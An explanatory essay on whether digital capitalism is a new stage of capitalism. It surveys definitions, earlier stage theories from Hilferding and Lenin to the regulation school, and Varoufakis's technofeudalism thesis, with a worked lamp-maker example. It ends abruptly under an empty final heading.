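# Is Digital Capitalism a New Stage of Capitalism?

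## What the question asks

Digital capitalism is a name for an economy in which firms earn much of their profit through digital networks, data and software. Writers have used the term since the 1990s, first about computerised finance and the internet, later about companies such as Google, Amazon and Uber, and now about the developers of artificial intelligence. Most of them agree that these companies have become rich and powerful, but they disagree about what has happened to the wider economic system and whether it amounts to a new stage of capitalism. The dispute is mostly among Marxist economists, sociologists and media scholars. Mainstream economists study the same firms under headings such as market power and seldom use the word "capitalism".

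Much of the argument concerns platforms, which are digital services that connect groups such as buyers, sellers, advertisers or drivers and set the rules for their dealings. Whether platforms' control over the economy makes a new stage of capitalism depends on how much they control, which is a question of fact, and on what one means by "capitalism" and "stage".

### What capitalism is

Capitalism is an economy in which privately owned firms hire labour, sell in markets and must reinvest profit to survive. Private ownership means that the factories, shops and servers belong to people or companies who may keep others out. Most people own no such property and live by working for a wage. Firms must reinvest because they compete, and a firm that fails to cut its costs or improve its product loses customers to one that does. A medieval landlord could spend the whole harvest on feasts and still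 be a landlord the next year, but a manufacturer who spends all the profit instead of reinvesting it will sooner or later go out of business.

Theorists weight these elements differently. Christian Fuchs, in *Digital Capitalism* (2022), compares many definitions. The economist Milton Friedman defined capitalism by private enterprise in a free market and left out wage labour. The sociologist Max Weber saw its core as the continuous, calculated pursuit of renewed profit. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright required both a class of people who must sell their labour and an economy coordinated by decentralised markets. Karl Marx also named two features, that products are normally commodities (goods made for sale) and that production aims at a surplus for the owner. Fuchs, following Marx, treats capitalism as a whole type of society, in which people accumulate political power and reputation as well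 as money.

The answer depends partly on the definition of capitalism. By Friedman's standard, a website whose owner decides which sellers each buyer will see is some distance from capitalism, though so is any old-fashioned monopoly. By Marx's, a warehouse worker who packs goods for an hourly wage is a capitalist's employee, whoever runs the website. Cédric Durand's *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* contrasts the definitions of two historians. Robert Brenner's narrow definition rests on property relations that force owners to innovate and everyone else to look for paid work. Fernand Braudel's broad one covers almost any system of exchange that aims at accumulating wealth. Under Braudel's definition, it is very hard to show that capitalism has ended, because nearly any change still fits.

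### Four sizes of change

The most modest possibility is that capitalism has not changed in kind. In that case, firms buy faster machines and some grow enormous, but they still earn money the way large firms did before.

A new business model changes how particular firms earn money. Dan Schiller (2011), in *Power Under Pressure*, identified three private ways to pay for a communications service: investors' capital, advertising and direct fees. A newspaper that switches from advertising to subscriptions changes its business model, but this may have little effect on the wider economy.

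A stage is a long period within one mode of production, with its own typical firms, sources of profit and relation to the state. The usual example is the period of giant industrial corporations that began around 1900. A business model can grow into a stage if it spreads so far that even firms without it have to adapt to those that use it.

The largest change is a new mode of production, which in Marxist theory means a new basic way of organising work and of taking the surplus from those who produce it. Evgeny Morozov's *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) gives a simple version of the contrast between two such modes, feudalism and capitalism. Feudal peasants had their own tools and livestock and the use of common land, and they ran their own work with little interference. The lord then openly took part of the product by custom or law, backed by the threat of violence. Marxists use the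 term extra-economic coercion for taking income through force, law or personal status. A wage worker under capitalism is legally free to refuse any employer but, having no land or tools to live from, must work for one of them. This dependence on the market, rather than the threat of violence, makes the worker give up the surplus.

Jonathan Pace's *The Concept of Digital Capitalism* (2018) defines capitalism both as an abstract system with core features and as a series of historical developments. This definition helps distinguish a new stage of capitalism, which adds to the series and keeps the core features, from a new mode of production, which removes at least one of them.

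Writers on digital capitalism often don't distinguish between these sizes of change, so two authors may use the term for very different ones. Fuchs reports that Timo Daum calls it a new accumulation model, that Sabine Pfeiffer calls it a phase of capitalism, and that Pace uses the phrase "mode of production" for it. Fuchs prefers "dimension", meaning that digital capitalism exists alongside other dimensions of the same capitalist society and does not replace them.

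### Where the term came from

The earliest use of the term "digital capitalism" that Fuchs could find is a 1993 cover story in the business magazine *Forbes*, "The Age of Digital Capitalism". It was an admiring article about derivatives (contracts such as options and futures, whose value depends on another asset) and the computers that made it possible to trade them in bulk.

The critical sense of the term comes from Schiller's *Digital Capitalism* (1999), the first book with the phrase in its title. Government agencies, military contractors and universities had built the early computer networks. Schiller traced how these networks came to serve mainly corporations, which used them to extend the market into more of social life. The book in places announces a "new epoch", but it also argues that capital was still at the centre. Schiller later explained the concept as a corrective to the enthusiasm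 of the late 1990s for a "New Economy", in which information technology had supposedly changed the rules. In *Digital capitalism*, an openDemocracy essay based on a 2015 talk, Schiller called the change "a phase-change" within capitalism, with older economic processes carrying on, which makes it a change the size of a stage.

Rival adjectives have multiplied since, and each picks out one feature as the decisive one:

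- *Platform capitalism*, Nick Srnicek's term, puts the weight on a type of firm, the intermediary that brings different groups of users together and collects data from their dealings.
- *Surveillance capitalism*, from Shoshana Zuboff, refers to the capture of personal data in order to predict and steer behaviour.
- *Cognitive capitalism*, which Yann Moulier Boutang helped to establish, refers to knowledge and other immaterial assets as the main form of wealth.
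- *Informational capitalism* gives the same central place to producing and processing information.

The argument for keeping the plainer word "digital" is that these features reinforce one another. *Commodification and Disruption*, an article on the theory of digital capitalism, describes how platforms generate data, artificial intelligence makes large amounts of it usable, and better recommendations strengthen the platform that collected it. On this view, the word "surveillance" alone leaves out market power and the treatment of workers.

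### The marketplace fee

The underlying dispute is about where certain incomes come from, which is easier to see in a small example than in the giant companies. Suppose a firm makes lamps. In a month it spends 50 on materials and 30 on wages, and sells the lamps for 100, leaving 20.

In Marxist theory, the materials add only their own cost of 50 to the price of the lamps, and the workers' labour adds the other 50. The workers receive 30 of that as wages. The remaining 20 is surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond their wages. Economists outside this tradition would not credit the 20 to labour alone, but they can accept the arithmetic. Surplus value is divided into profit, interest and rent. Profit is what the firm's owner keeps, and interest goes to lenders. Rent is income from controlling access to something scarce, rather than from producing and selling in competition.

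At first the firm sells its lamps directly, has no debts and keeps the whole 20 as profit. Then it moves its sales to an online marketplace, which charges a fee of 15.

| | Selling directly | Selling through the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Materials | 50 | 50 |
| Wages | 30 | 30 |
| Surplus | 20 | 20 |
| Kept by the lamp maker | 20 | 5 |
| Paid to the marketplace | 0 | 15 |

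The workers make the same lamps for the same pay, and the surplus is still 20, but the lamp maker now keeps only 5 of it. Its rate of profit, the surplus it keeps divided by its outlay on materials and wages, falls from 20/80, or 25 per cent, to 5/80, or 6.25 per cent.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis gives a general formula for this in the appendix to ZNetwork's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* (2026). The seller's profit rate is (ε − r)(1 − k), where ε is surplus value divided by wages, r is the platform's fee divided by wages, and k is the share of the outlay spent on materials and machines. For the lamp maker, that gives (20/30 − 15/30) × (1 − 50/80), or 6.25 per cent again.

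The example holds prices, wages and output constant. In practice, the lamp maker might raise prices, so that buyers pay part of the fee. It might cut wages to 20, which would raise the surplus to 30 and shift the burden to the workers. Or the marketplace might bring in so many new customers that the lamp maker ends up better off. These possibilities matter for the evidence, but they don't settle the conceptual question of what sort of income the 15 is.

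The 15 could be the price of a service. The marketplace spends money and hires people to run servers, find buyers and handle payments, and what remains of the 15 after those costs would be profit like any other firm's. A Marxist can say this even of a marketplace that adds no value of its own, because in Marx's account, as Morozov stresses, a firm with no workers still draws profit from surplus that workers produce elsewhere.

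The fee could also be a toll. The lamp maker pays because the buyers are on that site and are hard to reach elsewhere, much as a miller once paid the owner of a waterfall. The fee would then be rent, but how much of it counts as rent depends on the definition. For mainstream economists, rent is whatever a supplier receives above the amount needed to keep it supplying, so if the marketplace would have run its service for 6, the rent in a fee of 15 is 9. Marx used the term "absolute rent" for what a landowner charges for mere permission to use the land. Varoufakis models "cloud rent" on that idea and counts Amazon's whole commission, which he puts at up to forty per cent of the price, as rent. The same fee may therefore contain no rent, some rent or only rent, and we cannot tell which from company accounts, because accountants record profit and rent together.

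Even if the whole 15 is rent, it does not follow that capitalism is over. The lamp maker could have paid the same 15 to the landlord of a shop on a busy street, and landlords have always collected rent from capitalist firms. Varoufakis and his critics accept this, and Green Left's *Technofeudalism*, a socialist reply to him, emphasizes it. Anyone arguing for a break with capitalism therefore also has to show that such tolls have overtaken profit as the basis of the owners' wealth, or that the places where sellers pay them have stopped being markets.

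There are three positions in this debate. Varoufakis argues that capitalism has given way to a different mode of production, technofeudalism, in which platform owners live mainly by levying dues on dependent users and firms. Srnicek, Zuboff and the sociologist Philipp Staab describe, each in a different way, a new stage within capitalism, with new leading firms and new sources of profit added to a system of wage labour and markets. Morozov argues for continuity, because he sees platform companies as capitalist firms of a familiar kind and holds that force, monopoly and state support have always helped such firms get rich.

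### What a new stage would have to show

Large new companies are not enough to establish a stage, since every period of capitalism has had them. Four tests are more demanding.

For digital capitalism to be a new stage, the leading firms must draw their profit from a source that used to be marginal. In the lamp trade, the evidence would be a large and growing share of the surplus reaching owners through access fees, advertising charges or the use of data, instead of through the margin on lamps, as it used to. Growth in Amazon's own retail sales would not count, because a department store can grow in the same way.

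The form of competition must change too. Capitalist firms ordinarily win customers on price and quality. *Commodification and Disruption* describes platforms as standing above markets, where they decide who may enter, set the rules and settle disputes. If lamp makers now compete chiefly for a place in the search results, and the platform sells that place, then the form of competition has changed. Whether it has changed depends largely on how easily sellers and buyers can leave, because a platform that loses them to a cheaper rival is still competing on price.

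A claim that capitalism has entered a new stage also needs evidence that the relation between owners and workers has changed, meaning that firms hire, direct or pay people differently. The fee alone is not such evidence, because it moves money from one owner to another and leaves the lamp workers' situation unchanged. At Uber, software assigns the jobs, and passengers' ratings do some of the work of a middle manager. A more contested candidate for such a change is the unpaid activity of users, such as writing the customer reviews that benefit Amazon. It is disputed whether this activity is labour in the Marxist sense.

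Finally, the effects have to reach across the whole economy. *Commodification and Disruption* gives three signs of this: digital business models take a rising share of profits, control a rising share of economic life directly or indirectly, and serve as models for other companies. Counting employees would mislead, because digital companies also affect people they don't employ. Understanding Society's *Is there a new capitalism?* quotes figures from Srnicek's book showing that Google had around 60,000 direct employees, while the telephone company AT&T had 564,000 in 1962. The evidence should also include people who aren't on Google's or Amazon's payroll, such as a lamp maker who considers the marketplace's ranking when setting every price.

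Varoufakis objects to treating size as decisive. He points out that Adam Smith announced a new "commercial society" in the 1770s, when, in Varoufakis's view, the feudal part of the British economy was still larger than the capitalist part. That is a fair reason to take an early claim seriously. But the capitalist part later took over. Until digital business models do something comparable, the claim of a new stage is partly a forecast and needs a reason to expect that they will.

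## Earlier claims that capitalism had entered a new stage

Writers have announced new stages of capitalism since at least 1910, and most of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Many of these writers were Marxists who hoped for socialism, so they often combined a claim about the present stage with a prediction of how capitalism would end.

### Finance capital

In *Finance Capital*, the Austrian Marxist Rudolf Hilferding (1910) described how firms in the same industry were forming cartels, in which separate companies agree on prices or output, and trusts, in which they merge. He also described growing ties between banks and industrial companies.

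Hilferding explained the link between banks and industry through people's savings. Banks had to pay interest on deposits, so they had to lend or invest the money. As deposits grew, traders and speculators could no longer borrow all of it, and banks placed more in industry. Manufacturers came to rely on other people's capital, which they could get only through a bank. Hilferding used the term "finance capital" for bank money that was turned into factories and wages in this way.

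Banks also had a reason to promote monopoly. A merger that ended competition raised profits, and its organisers could sell shares priced on the higher profits. The American Sugar Trust of 1887 joined fifteen companies with a reported capital of 6.5 million dollars and issued 50 million dollars' worth of shares. It raised the price of refined sugar and could then pay a 10 per cent dividend on those shares, which came to 5 million dollars a year on the original capital of 6.5 million.

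Hilferding considered this a new stage because organised industry had replaced free competition and control over capital had passed to a small group of financiers. He expected these financiers to use the state to win tariffs and colonies, which would lead to war between capitalist countries. He also thought their control would make socialism easier to achieve, because a workers' government could take over the most important parts of large industry by seizing six large Berlin banks.

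War came in 1914 and revolution in Germany in 1918, but the new republic left the big banks in private hands, and Hilferding later served it twice as finance minister. The dominance of banks also proved less general than the theory implied. Hilferding had noted that English industry depended less on banks than German industry did, and by the late 1950s, according to Monthly Review's *Monopoly-Finance Capital* (2006), large American corporations were paying for investment out of their own funds. More recently, Maher and Aquanno, in a book reviewed in *Finance capital and U.S. imperialism*, claim that finance capital has re-emerged in the United States since the late 1970s, with asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard growing as commercial banks retreated.

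Hilferding also thought that merchants had permanently lost their power over producers and become mere agents of monopolised industry. But an online marketplace that takes 15 of a lamp maker's surplus of 20 is a kind of merchant, and it has power over the producer.

### The highest stage

Lenin's *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in 1916, adopted much of Hilferding's account and gave a sharper criterion for the new stage. Lenin argued that monopoly was replacing its opposite, free competition, which was the basic feature of capitalism. He listed five features of this stage: monopolies that decide economic life, the merger of bank and industrial capital, the growing importance of exporting capital as well as goods, international cartels that share out markets, and the completed division of the world's territory among the great powers.

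Lenin argued that this stage would produce wars because capitalist countries grew unevenly. Between 1892 and 1912 German output of pig iron rose from 4.9 to 17.6 million tons, while Britain's rose only from 6.8 to 9 million, yet Britain had far more colonies. Little land was left to seize, since European powers held nine-tenths of Africa by 1900, compared with one-tenth in 1876. A latecomer could expand only by taking territory from another power, and Lenin saw no way to do that under capitalism except by force.

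The German Marxist Karl Kautsky disagreed, regarding imperialism as a policy that finance capital preferred and that could therefore change. He thought the great powers might eventually form something like a cartel and exploit the world together without fighting. Lenin dismissed this as a fable. According to New Politics' *Neoliberal Imperialism*, Lenin also rejected the possibility of any further stage, and by "highest" he meant that socialist revolution was close.

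Lenin called the system "moribund capitalism" and considered the end of private ownership inevitable. But he added that capitalism was growing faster than before and might decay for "a fairly long period", so neither rapid growth nor a long delay could be evidence against his forecast.

Later events supported some parts of Lenin's theory and contradicted others. Revolution came in Russia in 1917, under his leadership, but not in the richest capitalist countries. The Second World War fits his account of rivalry between the powers. After 1945, however, the colonial empires broke up and the leading capitalist states stopped fighting one another, which is closer to what Kautsky had thought possible. Large corporations and the export of capital remained.

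Lenin described a stage in the sense used here. Cardoso, in *Dependent Capitalist Development in Latin America*, reads it as a new form of the capitalist mode of production, because private ownership and the exploitation of workers continued.

### The new era of the 1920s

During the American boom of the 1920s, business leaders, journalists and some economists who approved of capitalism spoke of a "new economic era". They claimed that mass production, better management and a central bank, the Federal Reserve, had made growth steady and ended serious slumps. In October 1929 the economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". The stock market crashed later that month, and by 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed.

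The optimists were right about the importance of mass production, but they mistook a good decade for a change in how the economy worked. People made a similar mistake in the late 1990s when they talked of a "New Economy", an idea Schiller set out to correct in his book on digital capitalism. Monthly Review connects such ideas with financial booms, when share prices seem no longer to depend on production. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the American stock market lost nearly half its value.

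### Monopoly capital

Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy's *Monopoly Capital* (1966) tried to update the theory of the monopoly stage for the post-war United States. Monthly Review's *Monopoly Capital at the Half-Century Mark* explains that they defined the stage by a change in the typical firm. A small nineteenth-century firm had to accept the market price, whereas a giant corporation with a few large rivals could set its own. Since a price war would hurt all of them, these corporations competed mainly by cutting costs and spending on sales.

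Suppose two companies dominate the lamp trade and each cuts its costs from 80 to 70 per lamp. Under price competition, each would lower its price, and buyers would get most of the saving. If both keep the price at 100, the surplus of each rises from 20 to 30 per lamp. Baran and Sweezy thought this was happening across the economy. The owners had to find a use for the extra money, but more lamp factories would only produce lamps that nobody bought. Advertising, military spending and an occasional great invention such as the car could absorb the surplus for a time. Baran and Sweezy thought that without these outlets the economy would normally stagnate.

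The book appeared during a long boom, and many economists thought its theory was out of date. In March 1973 Paul Samuelson and Kenneth Arrow, two of the best-known American economists, criticized Sweezy for not accepting that government management of demand had effectively ended the business cycle. A severe recession followed in 1974–75. Readers of the book were much better prepared for slow growth than people who shared its critics' optimism.

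It is less clear that the recession confirmed the theory's mechanism. Other economists, including some Marxists, blamed the recession on falling profits, which are hard to reconcile with a rising surplus. The theory was also hard to refute, because Baran and Sweezy could attribute a boom to temporary offsetting forces and explain a slump as a return to the normal state.

In 1991 Sweezy himself criticized the book for a different reason, that it had not foreseen the growth of finance. In the 1980s investors used borrowed money to buy large companies, which made corporations less stable than the theory had assumed. American debt rose from about one and a half times annual output in the 1970s to almost three and a half times in 2005. Sweezy thought that he and Baran had treated accumulation as the buildup of buildings and machines and neglected the buildup of financial claims.

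Mattick (1966) also objected to the whole idea of a monopoly stage, pointing out that Marx had already described how competition destroys competitors and concentrates capital. On that view, the old theory accounted for giant firms, so they didn't require a new one. Critics of the term "digital capitalism" now make much the same argument about platforms.

### Late capitalism and post-industrial society

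The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel published *Late Capitalism* in German in 1972, and his title has become the most popular of these labels. But he wrote that the period was "not a new epoch" but a further development of the one Lenin had described. Constant technical change distinguished the period. Firms earned extra profit chiefly by staying ahead of rivals in technology. Mandel called this profit "technological rent", a concept that Durand now applies to Big Tech.

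Mandel correctly argued, before the recession of the mid-1970s made it obvious, that the post-war boom was ending. He also argued that employers could defend their profits only if tighter credit brought unemployment back. Durand (2024), in *Introduction to Ernest Mandel's Late Capitalism*, sees this as the logic behind the sharp rise in American interest rates in 1979. Mandel also expected class conflict to bring the system to what he called "explosion point", but trade unions in most rich countries grew weaker instead. Durand adds that Mandel was mistaken about the limits to development in East Asia.

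Mandel's theory of profit was part of the problem. In Marxist theory only labour produces surplus value, so Mandel expected profit rates to fall as firms spent more on machines. If the lamp maker's spending on machines and materials rises from 50 to 100, while wages stay at 30 and the surplus at 20, its profit rate falls from 25 per cent to 20/130, or about 15 per cent. Bob Rowthorn and Michel Husson, whose objection Durand endorses, replied that technical progress also makes machines cheaper, so a fall in the profit rate is possible but not inevitable. If twice as much equipment and material still costs 50, for example, the rate stays at 25 per cent.

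Mandel applied the same reasoning to full automation. He argued that an economy without workers would produce no surplus value, so capitalism could never automate all production. No economy has come close enough to full automation to test this. Economists who reject the labour theory of value do not expect such a limit, because the owner of a factory without workers could still sell lamps for more than they cost to make if people had money to buy them.

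The American sociologist Daniel Bell proposed a rival label in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). He argued that a new kind of society was emerging as employment moved from factories to services and theoretical knowledge became the main source of innovation. He expected scientists and engineers to gain influence while business owners lost it. Manufacturing's share of American jobs did fall, from about a quarter in 1970 to less than a tenth, but most scientists and engineers in industry still work for companies whose owners keep control and the profits. Mandel rejected the term "post-industrial" because he thought late capitalism was bringing industrial methods to every branch of the economy. A call centre that times each conversation, for example, is a service business that manages its staff much as a factory does.

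### Fordism and the two-part test

In the mid-1970s a group of French economists, including Michel Aglietta, Robert Boyer and Alain Lipietz, began asking how capitalism could be stable for decades when it is prone to crises. Their answer, regulation theory, has two parts, and both must be present for a new stage to exist.

In regulation theory, a regime of accumulation is a lasting pattern that keeps production and consumption in step. It includes how income is divided into wages, profits and taxes, and what people demand, as Brenner and Glick explain in *The Regulation Approach*. A mode of regulation is the set of institutions that hold this pattern together. Regulation theorists usually look at five: the monetary system, the relation between employers and workers, the form of competition, the role of the state, and the country's place in the world economy. Brenner and Glick note that these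 theorists give the most weight to the relation between employers and workers.

The two parts are easiest to see in Fordism, the theorists' name for the post-war system of mass production and mass consumption. If an assembly line doubles the number of lamps each worker makes but wages stay the same, workers can't buy twice as many lamps, and unsold stock piles up. If union contracts raise wages in step with output, and unemployment benefits keep people buying in bad years, sales can grow with production. The matching growth of output and demand is the regime of accumulation, while the contracts and benefits are part of the mode of regulation. On this account, the 1920s had the assembly lines but not the institutions, which helps to explain why the "new era" ended in the Depression.

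The test explained Fordism well, but the period that followed has been harder to explain. *Regulation theory*, an encyclopaedia entry, gives the best-known sequence as Fordism followed by post-Fordism, a name that only places the new period after the old one. Boyer saw growth led by financial markets in the 1990s as a candidate to succeed Fordism. But in *Polity in the Era of Global Finance* he concluded that it was doubtful, both in theory and on the evidence, whether such a regime was viable, and the 2008 financial crisis gave this conclusion some support. *Forty years of the French regulation school* attributes the difficulty of explaining the period after Fordism to the school's inadequate view of the basic features of capitalism, after it had moved away from Marxism in the 1980s.

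To pass the test, digital capitalism must have both a pattern of growth that platforms sustain and institutions that stabilise it. Several writers have tried to show that it does. Törnberg (2023), in *How platforms govern*, argues that existing trends continued until they produced a break. *Platform economy as a new form of capitalism* more cautiously expects platforms to accelerate some trends already under way. As long as courts and legislatures disagree about whether Uber drivers, for instance, are employees, the relation between employers and workers on platforms looks unsettled, and it is hard to show that institutions have stabilised growth.

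### Postcapitalism

The British journalist Paul Mason made a bolder claim in *PostCapitalism* (2015). Once a program has been written or a song recorded, another copy costs almost nothing to make. Competition should therefore push the price towards zero, and a firm that cannot charge for its product cannot make a profit. Mason saw Wikipedia and free software as early examples of an economy outside the market, and he thought information technology would eventually undermine capitalism. He combined this with the theory that capitalism moves in waves of about fifty years. In his view, employers had prolonged the latest wave by holding down wages, whereas in the past they had been forced to innovate.

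Mason did not expect a quick or automatic transition, so a decade is too short to refute him, but the evidence so far is unfavourable. Wikipedia and free software have survived, but companies have found ways to make money from things that are cheap to copy, by selling subscriptions and advertising or renting out the computers on which free software runs. Mason knew that monopolies would try to keep prices up and treated this as a sign that capitalism was under strain. It may instead be an ordinary way for capitalist firms to make money, which is one of the points that believers in technofeudalism and their critics dispute.

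### How far the record counts

Hilferding, Lenin, and Baran and Sweezy were right that giant corporations would last, and the largest firms' share of American corporate assets has risen for about a century. Bell was right about the growth of services, and Mandel about the end of the postwar boom. These writers' forecasts of a final crisis or a new ruling group were much less accurate. Such forecasts need different evidence from claims about economic structure. Hilferding could document a cartel from company reports, but to predict socialism he had to guess how workers, governments and armies would behave in a crisis.

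The regulation school's account of Fordism has lasted well partly because it involved little forecasting. Aglietta published his main book on it in 1976, when the system was already breaking down and its outline was visible. Writers on digital capitalism don't have that advantage, and they may be overlooking the next important change, as Baran and Sweezy overlooked finance. Pavlov (2021), in *What is New in New Capitalism?*, similarly argues that recent theories of data and computation neglect the financial capitalism on which the economy ultimately depends.

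The failures are a reason to distrust any prediction that capitalism is about to end, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests because the theories were not independent. Lenin borrowed from Hilferding, Baran and Sweezy reworked both, and Mandel built on Lenin, so one mistaken assumption about working-class revolution could make several forecasts wrong. Past failed predictions also do not show that the next one will fail. European feudalism survived plague and peasant revolts for centuries before it ended. Varoufakis claims that capitalism has already ended, so the most important evidence is how platform owners make their money now.

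## The argument that platforms have replaced capitalism

In his 2023 book, *Technofeudalism: What Killed Capitalism*, former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis claimed that capitalism has ended. Several Marxist reviewers rejected this claim, and he replied in an essay that ZNetwork published in 2026. In it, he disowns several positions that critics had attributed to him and defends a narrower claim than the word "technofeudalism" suggests.

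### What Varoufakis does not claim

Varoufakis thinks that capital is more dominant than ever and that its growth has produced a mode of production with no precedent, rather than a return to the Middle Ages. A feudal lord could live off inherited land that he never improved, while Google and Microsoft spend vast sums on machines. Varoufakis calls them capitalist enterprises as ruthless as those of Edison and Ford.

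He also accepts that rent is as old as capitalism. The economist David Ricardo warned in the early nineteenth century that landlords would take a growing part of the surplus as markets expanded. The giant corporations that Baran and Sweezy described added monopoly profits, and finance added rents after fixed exchange rates broke down in the 1970s.

Varoufakis also rejects the idea that data is the new land. Radio and television stations already gave away programmes to sell their audience's attention, and personal data made that business more precise. He adds that surveillance capitalism cannot be a deep transformation because it would disappear if a law gave people full property rights over their data. This is a weak test. French legislators abolished feudal dues between 1789 and 1793, but that does not show that feudalism was superficial.

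Varoufakis thinks persuaders no longer necessarily share the interests of the companies that pay them. An advertising agency worked for Coca-Cola and shared its interest in selling more drinks, but a platform can profit at the expense of the companies that advertise on it. He takes an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. A business that gets even 10 per cent of its revenue through Google finds it very costly to leave, so Google can push it down the search results and charge it to climb back up.

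### Machines that make no commodities

Varoufakis builds his case on Marx's idea that a commodity is something made for sale. When Amazon rents out server space or YouTube charges for a film, the company is selling a commodity, and its machines are ordinary capital. When Google answers a search for free, or Amazon's voice assistant Alexa recommends a bicycle, the user buys nothing. Varoufakis calls machines used this way cloud capital, which produces no commodities but gives its owners power over what people do.

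Varoufakis's main example is Alexa. Users train Alexa in their habits by giving it instructions, and they come to trust it because its suggestions are useful. When they then buy a product it recommends, Amazon takes a commission, which Varoufakis calls cloud rent, although Amazon had no part in making the product. He expects the makers of AI chatbots to switch from subscriptions to this business model or fail.

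Critics have pointed out that Alexa has lost Amazon billions of dollars. Varoufakis replies that the loss is an accounting illusion, because Amazon's accountants do not credit the device with the sales it brings in elsewhere. That may well be true, since companies often sell one product cheaply to promote another. But if so, the accounts also cannot establish that Alexa earns a large rent.

The comparison with television is harder for him. He says that a broadcaster could never do what Alexa does, because Alexa responds to each person separately and in real time. That is a reason to think Alexa persuades people better, but it doesn't show whether anyone is selling a commodity. A lamp maker that pays for a higher place in the search results buys a service from the platform, much as it might buy thirty seconds of airtime. Morozov makes a related objection, treating Google as an ordinary firm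 whose products are search results.

Norris and Espinosa, in *A Marxian Political Economy of Big Tech and AI*, argue from Marx's texts that platforms do produce commodities. Marx counted transport as productive because it sells movement, even though it makes no new object, and Norris and Espinosa say the same of moving data. They also cite American government figures for 2022, when the digital economy made up 10 per cent of GDP. Infrastructure accounted for 31 per cent of its gross output, priced services such as cloud computing and telecommunications for 42 per cent, and online commerce, the only part they class as unproductive, for 27 per cent. These figures show that most of the digital sector's output is sold at a price, but they cover telephone companies as well as platforms, so they cannot show how much of Amazon's income is rent.

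Amazon earns most of its profit from cloud computing. Varoufakis regards this as a joint venture in rent extraction rather than a market between businesses, because customers such as Uber, Airbnb and Meta rent the servers to run their own cloud capital. But the same reasoning would make Uber's electricity supplier a partner in rent extraction too.

### Amazon as a planning agency

Varoufakis regards markets and profits as the two pillars of capitalism, so his claim that Amazon's site is not a market matters more to his case. In *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (2025), he compares the site with Gosplan, the Soviet State Planning Committee. Gosplan matched the supply of steel, cement or clothing with demand without using market prices. It set prices afterwards to meet political aims, such as keeping basic goods affordable.

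Varoufakis sees the same order of events, with matching first and price second, when someone types "espresso machines" into Amazon's search box. Using its record of that person's earlier searches, purchases and reviews, the software picks out a few sellers and steers the shopper towards the highest price he or she will accept. Prices balance supply and demand in an ordinary market, but on Amazon, he argues, they serve to maximise the owner's rent. Amazon also isolates shoppers, who see only as much of other buyers as the software allows, whereas buyers can talk to one another even in a monopolised market.

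Amazon's resemblance to Soviet planning is closest on its search page and weaker elsewhere. Soviet planners gave factories output targets, whereas a lamp maker on Amazon decides how many lamps to produce, sets the price, may sell through other shops, and bears the loss if the lamps don't sell. Supermarket shoppers, like Amazon's, rarely meet the manufacturers, and American Affairs' *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism* notes that supermarkets have squeezed their suppliers for decades. French farmers were protesting against this in the 1960s.

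Matching buyers and sellers by computer does not abolish a market. Electronic stock exchanges pair people who never learn each other's names, and everyone calls them markets. But an exchange matches orders by published rules that put the best price first, while Amazon can rank sellers as it likes and change the ranking without telling them. Varoufakis's strongest point is therefore about Amazon's discretion and secrecy. He makes similar claims about Instacart, a grocery delivery company that he says charges customers different prices, and about how Uber sets drivers' pay.

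Others had compared American retailers with Soviet planning before him. According to Third Bit's *Big Tech is Soviet* (2026), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* that Soviet planners failed because they lacked the computing power to coordinate a complex economy, and they compare the Soviet case with Walmart and Amazon. They were asking whether planning can work. Walmart has planned its own supplies on a huge scale while remaining, by almost any definition, a capitalist company.

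### Users who build the machine

In the New Left Review interview *Quantity to Quality*, Varoufakis says that unpaid people now produce capital directly for the first time. A textile manufacturer who wanted a steam engine had to buy one from James Watt, who had to pay the workers who built it. Meta gets much of what makes Instagram valuable from people who post photographs without pay. He distinguishes this from unpaid housework, which in his account helps capitalism by keeping workers fed and clothed but doesn't itself produce capital.

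Each photograph a user posts also makes Instagram harder to leave, because the user has more pictures and followers to lose. Users therefore help build the platform that keeps them there, and Varoufakis calls them cloud serfs. He calls Uber drivers and others who work for wages or piece rates under the direction of software cloud proles, and firms that depend on platforms for their customers vassals. He doesn't see successful influencers as an exception, because they are users whom the platform pays for drawing in many others who work for nothing.

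The historian Henry Snow objected that people can leave platforms and do so all the time. Varoufakis replied that Marxists should not be impressed by this formal freedom, since wage workers are also free to quit. The analogy is weak for Instagram users, who lose contacts and a pastime by leaving, whereas a worker who gives up wages may not eat. It fits much better for a lamp maker that gets most of its orders through one marketplace.

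This reply also weakens the feudal half of his label. If users and sellers stay because they would lose too much by leaving, and not because of extra-economic coercion, their dependence is of the kind that Marxists usually consider typical of capitalism. Varoufakis, who told the interviewer that he is "not a Brennerite", can accept this because he defines capitalism by two other changes: power passed from the owners of land to the owners of machines, and wealth came to accumulate as profit instead of rent.

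By that definition, his argument depends on rent overtaking profit. On a broader definition, he concedes that most elements of capitalism remain, since the companies are privately owned, employ wage workers and, by his own account, reinvest trillions. Only the disappearance of markets would then count as a break with capitalism.

### What the rent does to profits

The appendix to the essay turns the argument into equations. Varoufakis divides the economy into a productive department, where workers produce all the value, and a technofeudal department, which produces none and collects cloud rent. For a firm making consumer goods, his equation (2) is the formula that gave the lamp maker's profit rate:

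profit rate = (ε − r)(1 − k)

Varoufakis calls ε, the surplus divided by wages, the exploitation rate.

A firm with ε = 1.0, r = 0.2 and k = 0.6 that lays out 100 spends 60 on machines and materials and 40 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 40. Without a platform, its profit rate is 40 per cent. If a platform takes 8, which is 0.2 of the wage bill, the firm keeps 32 and its profit rate falls to 32 per cent. The equation gives the same result: (1.0 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32.

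The appendix first defines the exploitation rate as the surplus divided by the whole outlay on machines and labour, but the proof of the profit equation divides the surplus by wages alone. Only the second definition works. With the first, ε would be 40/100, and the formula would give 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, for a firm that earns 40 per cent. The slip doesn't affect equation (2), because the cloud rent in it is also a ratio to wages.

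The 8 could just as well go to a landlord, as could the lamp maker's fee. Any sign of a different system therefore has to come from the other part of the model, which describes how the two departments develop over time.

### The endless cycle

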